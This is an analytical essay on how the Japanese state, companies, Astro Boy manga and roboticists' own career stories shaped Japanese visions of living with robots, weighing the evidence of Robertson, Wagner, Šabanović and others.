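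Robertson reported in 2010 that the government's plan set aside $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. The word "renovation" describes the Inobe family's living arrangements better than it describes the plan. The Inobes live in a traditional household, but much of the story's portrayal of work and childcare is fairly liberal.

### Fast videos and honorary citizens

Companies also present an idealised picture of robots. In her 2018 column, Robertson wrote that publicity videos typically speed up a robot's movements, sometimes to between ten and thirty times the real speed, and that heavy editing makes the movements look smooth. She told White that the situations in the videos do not represent real conditions either.

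Someone who has seen only such videos may be enthusiastic about a machine that does not exist. The videos could therefore cause the same confusion as comics, and perhaps more of it, because readers know that Astro Boy is a drawing.

Robertson also cites the honorary papers given to robots. Besides the family registers, Shibe and Tebble mention special residency permits. They say that the rules of national membership give robots more civil rights than some people have. This is too strong, because a cartoon character cannot use a residency permit. The comparison with Korean residents shows that officials will grant a robot honorary Japanese status while the law treats people born in the country as foreigners. It is less clear that the comparison shows anything about how people would live with a robot.

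### Astro Boy and nuclear energy

According to Abaza, Robertson claims that Astro Boy improved the image of peaceful nuclear energy. If so, a fictional robot helped promote a national policy. The hero's name and power source make this plausible, and Tezuka described a similar intention. He recalled hearing of a hydrogen bomb test on Christmas Island, wishing that people could use such science peacefully, and deciding to write about a country that did.

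In a chapter of Jawinski and Richter's *Fissures. Nuclear Post-War Japan* (2024), Yamamoto Akihiro points out that this memory cannot be right, because the first test on Christmas Island took place in 1957 and *Ambassador Atom* began in 1951. Yamamoto thinks Tezuka had probably seen newspaper reports predicting an American test. He also notes that the comic did not explicitly give Astro Boy a nuclear engine until April 1956, four years into the series.

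The comics of the 1950s also show the dangers of nuclear energy. In "The Red Cat" (1953), a repair makes Astro Boy so powerful that he sets fire to whatever he holds, and Dr Ochanomizu warns that anyone who touches him will die of radiation. In another story from that year, Astro Boy finds forced labourers in a secret uranium mine, where they die after about five years.

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll exposed the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat to fallout. A few months later, Tezuka published a story about a radioactive ghost ship full of test animals. Peaceful nuclear energy also causes a disaster in "Atlas" (1956), where engineers use it to clear the Japanese Alps for farmland and set off an eruption of Mount Fuji.

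Meanwhile, newspapers were promoting nuclear energy directly. The *Yomiuri Shinbun* ran 31 articles about it in early 1954. An exhibition on its peaceful uses began touring in November 1955 and drew more than 2.6 million visitors. Yamamoto finds that the dark side of nuclear energy began to disappear gradually from *Astro Boy* only in the 1960s, when the television series made the hero more popular than ever.

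Robertson's claim therefore fits the television character much better than the early comic. During the main newspaper campaign, Tezuka gave children reasons to fear nuclear energy as well as to hope for it. By the time his hero became simply cheerful, Japan had already decided to buy its first power reactor. The character may have helped to keep nuclear energy popular, but Yamamoto's study does not measure what readers or viewers thought.

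### A national history of robots

In *The making of national robot history in Japan*, Kovacic (2018) examined how the government and companies put together a national history that traces the "lineage" of modern robots back through generations of Japanese craftsmen. In 2005, for example, Toshiba celebrated its 130th anniversary at the National Science Museum with an event about the "DNA of passion" that had begun with an old clock.

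Šabanović describes how the 2005 World Expo in Aichi displayed several mechanical dolls at the entrance to its Robot Pavilion as forerunners of today's robots. Brødsgaard (2025), in *Imagining New Futures*, notes that such dolls used Dutch clockwork technology, and cites Šabanović's finding that they were rediscovered only in the 1960s.

Companies also used Astro Boy. Kovacic quotes an engineer behind Honda's walking robot ASIMO, who recalled that the first thing he heard when he joined the company was "Make Atom!"

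Kovacic's study supports Robertson's view that the state and companies shape how people in Japan picture robots. But it also undermines part of her 2010 explanation, which counted the mechanical dolls among the cultural reasons for Japan's interest in robots. If ministries and companies have spent years presenting those dolls as the ancestors of robots, the dolls are famous partly because of that promotion, and their fame cannot easily explain why the public welcomed it. Astro Boy's reputation as the inspiration for Japanese robotics raises the same problem.

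### Did the robots arrive?

Officials had high hopes for robots. The Robot Policy Study Group's *Report* repeats a 2004 forecast that the domestic robot market would grow from 0.5 trillion yen to 1.8 trillion in 2010 and 6.2 trillion in 2025. Robertson was just as hopeful, forecasting a robot in every household by 2016.

Whether that prediction came true depends on what counts as a robot. In 2020, Robertson told Huang that the successful household robots were vacuum cleaners, toilets, bathtubs and rice cookers. If a rice cooker counts, most Japanese households probably had a robot well before 2016. But she had been writing about humanoid household robots, which did not become common. She told Huang that Pepper, a talking humanoid sold by SoftBank, often malfunctioned.

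Inobē had not arrived by 2025, although machines can now do much of what it does in the story. A vacuum cleaner can clean the floor, a modern bath can fill itself, and Yumiko could check on her phone when everyone will be home. Families still lack a single machine with a body that does all this and counts as a younger brother.

Recent government projects are still working towards companion robots. Sugano Shigeki of Waseda University, whom Robertson quoted in 2010, had predicted that they would be the next big industry after cars and computers. Waseda University's *We exhibited at the Osaka–Kansai Expo* (August 2025) reported that his state-funded project had demonstrated robots that help people put on socks and fold laundry. About 15,000 people visited the stand in two weeks.

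*One Smart Robot per Person for Life* (2025), a progress report from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, describes a project that aims to give each person one robot for life. In the 2024 financial year, the latest the report covers, researchers were still studying how to make such robots practical and whether people in different cultures would accept them.

Smaller devices may reach homes sooner. In a government-backed project, Miyashita, Gotō and colleagues built Tomori, a robot that uses a language model to talk to people with dementia. It reminds them to take their medicine and answers their repeated questions. The team tried it in several homes in the town of Sunagawa during the 2025 financial year and estimates that it saves families about thirty minutes a day.

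The economy ministry (METI)'s current plans concern workplaces more than homes. *Future Robot Policy* (June 2025) set out two main aims: to create an open platform for developing robots, and to build regional networks that help small firms adopt them. It noted that many such firms are short of staff and do not know where to begin.

### What official stories can show

The Inobe story is good evidence of what a group of officials and advisers wanted Japan to look like, but not of what other people wanted. Shibe and Tebble think Robertson's book concentrates too much on the government, although they credit her with quoting Japanese critics of the government's plans.

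Brødsgaard studies how these visions of life with robots are presented to the public at the Miraikan, a national science museum in Tokyo. Since November 2023, children there have been able to meet cuddly robots and then walk through a model town with a tablet, following one of three stories about living with robots. Brødsgaard argues that the museum uses the idea that Japanese people love robots to justify a future with them.

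But Robertson stresses that visitors do not simply absorb the message. Some visitors to an earlier exhibition said they saw robots mainly as convenient tools and preferred ASIMO to a lifelike android. The exhibits' popularity does not show that people want to live with robots, since enjoying a few minutes with a robot dog is different from agreeing to be looked after by a robot in old age.

The promotion alone proves little about how the public already felt about robots. It might suggest that officials doubted the public's enthusiasm, because people who already love robots should need less persuading, but companies also advertise products that are already popular. To show that the promotion worked, a study would have to compare people's attitudes before and after they read about the Inobes, or compare readers with similar people who had never heard of them.

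The government asked the public for ideas while it was preparing the plan. According to the Cabinet Office, 385 suggestions for the society of 2025 came in during the last months of 2006. Takaichi wrote in her preface that she had read them all, and that people wanted long and healthy lives, safety, fulfilling work and family life, and security in old age. Her list does not mention robots, but it covers only broad hopes, and some of the 385 suggestions may well have been for robots.

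## What roboticists say drew them to the field

Many roboticists mention Astro Boy when they explain why they chose their work, though the comic's influence on the public's view of robots is hard to trace. Robertson reported in 2016 that every robot laboratory she had visited displayed posters or figurines of him, and that she was told nearly all the others in Japan did too. She added that Doraemon was especially popular with younger roboticists. At least one researcher, Ōsawa Masahiko, has made building Doraemon a serious goal. Tohoku University's library included his 2020 book, whose title means roughly "Building Doraemon in Earnest", in a 2025 display on humans and robots.

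Astro Boy figurines in every laboratory suggest that roboticists are happy for visitors to connect their work with the character. The figurines are weak evidence of why anyone became an engineer, because someone may have bought one as a joke years after choosing a career.

### Legitimacy and inspiration

Robertson wrote in The American Interest in 2010 that roboticists "claim legitimacy and inspiration" from friendly fictional robots. A child who reads a comic and wants to build the robot in it has found inspiration, but legitimacy requires other people to agree that the work deserves money and goodwill.

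Humanoid robots need legitimacy more than most machines do. In *Materials of Imagination*, the anthropologist Kemiksiz (2019) points out that they still do no job better than every alternative, and quotes a Japanese roboticist who admits they are not yet good for practical use. Researchers seeking years of funding for such a machine, much of it from the state, benefit from a goal that officials and taxpayers already like.

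Their stories can still be true. A roboticist may have loved both Astro Boy and model trains as a boy, but only the Astro Boy memory is useful in a grant application or a newspaper interview. He will sincerely tell that story more often, and after twenty years it may be the only one anyone has heard.

Some engineers openly say they need public support. In *Der Astro Boy-Diskurs*, a study of how Astro Boy became a guiding image for robotics, Wagner quotes a 2002 interview with the engineer Kitano Hiroaki. Kitano said that robots would have great difficulty entering society if only industry and science promoted them, and that people first needed a cultural idea of what the new robots were.

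Roboticists at Waseda University went from reading stories about friendly robots to writing them. In 2002 they began publishing *The Book of Wabot*, a series that introduced humanoid robots to the public. The fifth volume, *Making Helpful Robots*, came out in December 2004. According to the CiNii library catalogue, it has 31 pages, with text in Japanese and English by Sugano Shigeki and pictures by Yabuno Ken. Šabanović quotes other volumes in which the roboticists call robots "machines with hearts" and "a third existence" between living and non-living things. Readers could not easily distinguish the roboticists' research from their hopes.

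### The case for Astro Boy

In a 2005 book that Wagner quotes, Umetani Yōji, an emeritus professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, wrote that the "Astro Boy dream" inspires and guides Japanese robotics. He said that leading researchers firmly believe robotics would not exist without stories and novels, and that they study robotics because they have dreamed of Astro Boy since middle school.

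Umetani meant this partly as a complaint. He thought robotics in universities and research institutes had become "dream-oriented", with researchers following their private dreams and building machines of little or no practical use. He wrote that the few presentable robots appeared mainly in shows, like the mechanical dolls of the Edo period. His testimony is more credible because he was not trying to flatter the field. But he was describing his colleagues' motives more than his own, and since he found them unrealistic, he had a reason to exaggerate how much a comic influenced them.

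According to Wagner, Hirose Masato, the chief developer of ASIMO, confirmed that Honda's president gave the order to build an Astro Boy in 1986. The laboratory kept a complete edition of the comic on a shelf, and the team used it as inspiration, though not as a blueprint. This is good evidence that Astro Boy influenced one of Japan's best-known robots, but not that it led the team to become engineers, since they already were when the order came.

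Researchers also credited Astro Boy long before the publicity of the 2000s. In March 1986 the journal of the Robotics Society of Japan printed a discussion between Tezuka and six researchers, who repeatedly stressed how much the character had influenced their work. Tezuka disagreed, saying he thought their real motive was the human wish to create a likeness of oneself. He was unlikely to know their motives better than they did, and he was tired of hopeful readings of his comic. But the researchers may have exaggerated his influence out of politeness to a famous author.

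Takahashi (2003), an editor at the research institute ATR, wrote in an editorial for a robot-themed issue of the institute's magazine that several generations of children who grew up watching *Astro Boy* were now robotics researchers in Japan. The ages fit, since a child of eight who saw the first television series in 1963 was 48 in 2003, old enough to run a laboratory.

### Memory and missing comparisons

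Most of these stories are recollections from decades later. People who have spent their careers building robots will naturally remember the robots in their childhood stories better than the rockets. Interviews and anniversaries can also encourage them to credit manga. In 2002 the manga critic Yonezawa Yoshihiro published a book of interviews in which he asked roboticists directly how robot manga had influenced them. Astro Boy's fictional birthday was 7 April 2003, and Wagner found more than 300 articles mentioning the character that year in the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* and the weekly magazine *AERA*.

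The stories also come only from people who entered the field, although millions of children enjoyed *Astro Boy* and went into other work. A fair test would compare roboticists with people in another field, such as chemists of the same age. If the chemists had loved the comic just as much, it would do little to explain why the roboticists chose their field. The closest thing to a statistic in Wagner's study is a claim by the science journalist Tajika Nobukazu that robotics researchers make up an unusually large share of Japan's scientists. But Japan also has an unusually large robot industry, which gives students a more ordinary reason to choose the subject.

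At least one founder of the field was too old to have grown up with Astro Boy. Kato Ichirō, who started the humanoid robot project at Waseda University, was born in 1925 and was in his mid-twenties when Tezuka first drew the character. Waseda University's *WABOT*, a short account of the project, says the team made the robot resemble a person because forecasters expected robots to spread from factories to service industries, where they would need a human appearance and human abilities.

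Fiction has also drawn people into robotics outside Japan. Kemiksiz quotes a 2009 article in which Asada and colleagues wrote that *Star Wars* in the United States and *Astro Boy* in Japan had motivated many robotics researchers. If that is right, *Astro Boy* may explain why some Japanese engineers build robots, but Japan is not unusual in having roboticists who were inspired by fiction.

Kemiksiz also noticed that many roboticists, especially early- and mid-career ones, avoid giving personal opinions about popular culture in academic settings. Published career stories may therefore come disproportionately from senior roboticists, who risk less by sounding sentimental.

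Even an accurate career story describes only the engineer, not the general public. Takahashi went further, writing that most Japanese people feel positive about humanoid robots with Astro Boy in mind, but he gave no evidence for this in the editorial. A comic could easily persuade a few thousand children to build robots without making anyone else want to own one.

### The wish to understand people

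In 2010, Robertson reported a different motive, telling Tamari that roboticists "almost uniformly claim" to build robots because they are interested in what a human being is. The android builder Ishiguro gave a similar reason in a passage she quoted that year: "Since we want to understand human beings, we build androids." He argued that a mechanical-looking robot is enough for studying how people treat machines, but not how they treat each other.

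Robertson's example was CB2, a robot child that the Japan Science and Technology Agency unveiled in 2007. It was 1.2 metres tall, weighed 33 kilograms and moved like a child between one and three years old. Its makers used data on child development to build it, then used it to study child development. Robertson also pointed out that experiments on a humanoid avoid some of the ethical and legal problems of experiments on people.

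Robertson's word "claim" is as important here as it was with Astro Boy, because this motive is also useful to roboticists. A humanoid that cannot do housework may still be respectable as a scientific instrument. But the motive is more than a convenient excuse, since Kemiksiz (2020), in *An Ethnography of Robotics*, found that researchers do use laboratory robots to study human thought and behaviour, as well as to develop better robots.

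A roboticist can be drawn to the field both by a childhood hero and by scientific questions about people. Fukuda Toshio, who wrote a book teaching robotics through *Astro Boy*, valued the character for getting students interested in the subject, and thought the purpose of such research was to understand people more deeply. Ishiguro and his co-authors connected the two motives in a 2007 introduction to robotics. They thought engineers could eventually match Astro Boy's physical powers, but that making a robot as friendly as he is would take more research into the human mind.

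Still, roboticists talked about manga to a manga critic and about human nature to an anthropologist. Foreign colleagues drew another kind of answer from Takanishi Atsuo of Waseda, who has worked closely with Italian researchers. In Asia Research News' *Prof. Atsuo Takanishi*, he recalls often being asked what robots mean to Japanese people, and he credits these conversations with giving him "humanistic ways of thinking". All of these people may be sincere, but the listener seems to have some influence on which motive they mention first.

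### How engineers use the story

In Wagner's account, Astro Boy became a guiding image because he was useful to many people. Readers and publishers asked Tezuka for a hopeful view of technology, and by the mid-1960s textbooks on computers and factory automation included pictures of Astro Boy. He gave the media a national hero and roboticists a mascot whom everyone liked. By 2003 he had lost much of his popularity with children, and Wagner follows Ito in arguing that companies, newspapers and roboticists had to revive him. On the character's birthday, Tezuka's son ceremonially brought an Astro Boy robot to life at a robot show in Yokohama.

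Wagner concludes that Astro Boy clearly shows the importance of fiction for both the creation and the acceptance of robots in Japan. Her evidence supports the claim about creation much better than the one about acceptance, because it includes engineers describing their work but no measure of what the public thought before and after reading the comic.

Šabanović observed engineers using culture in this way. In 2005 she spent four months at a national research institute in Tsukuba, visited sixteen other laboratories and interviewed twenty-five researchers. They generally brought up culture without being asked. They knew she was comparing Japan with the United States, which may have prompted them, although she found the same themes in their publications and daily work. Shibata Takanori, who designed Paro, presented it as a continuation of the crafts of his home town, Nanto. She noted that this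 story leaves out the years of development elsewhere, including his time as a visiting scholar at MIT and in Zurich.

She also describes how the team behind HRP-2, a humanoid meant for construction sites and homes, considered modelling its appearance on Astro Boy but decided against it. One member had blueprints of Astro Boy on his office wall, labelled as if he were the next robot in the series. The team also considered holding its final demonstration on Astro Boy's birthday.

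The main objection to modelling HRP-2 on Astro Boy was technical. The company building the robot had experience with designs in which the outer shell carries the weight, and Astro Boy's slim, rounded body would have left too little room for the parts. The engineers also worried that the public would expect an exact copy, and that people would object to a child doing heavy labour. As one put it, "we cannot make him work, since he is just a boy". They hired an artist known for *Patlabor*, an animated series about robots that do construction and police work. Although Astro Boy was familiar to them, they chose another fictional robot that suited the engineering better.

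Gray (2026), who did fieldwork in Japan in 2025, objects in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* to how critics have handled such stories. Gray accepts that the work of Robertson, Šabanović and Kovacic is still important, but thinks this literature has mostly treated what roboticists say about culture as discourse to take apart, and has paid too little attention to the commitments that guide what they build.

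In Gray's interviews at Waseda, one researcher said of Japan's friendship with robots, "We started from manga, comics, animation." He and his colleagues want to make a household robot that can care for people, and one of them described it as "a very gentle creature". Such language describes a design goal, which a critic would miss by asking only whose interests it serves.

The objection is a fair warning, but it applies less well to Šabanović, who followed the HRP-2 team's reasoning down to the shape of the robot's body. Even when researchers' commitment is real, their account of its origin may be wrong. The Waseda researchers might want gentle robots because they grew up with Astro Boy, or because frail old people need gentle handling. One of them also appealed to Shinto, an explanation that the roboticists Frumer interviewed had dismissed. Another chose Baymax, the soft white robot from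 a Disney film, as his example of a robot whose shape makes people trust it.
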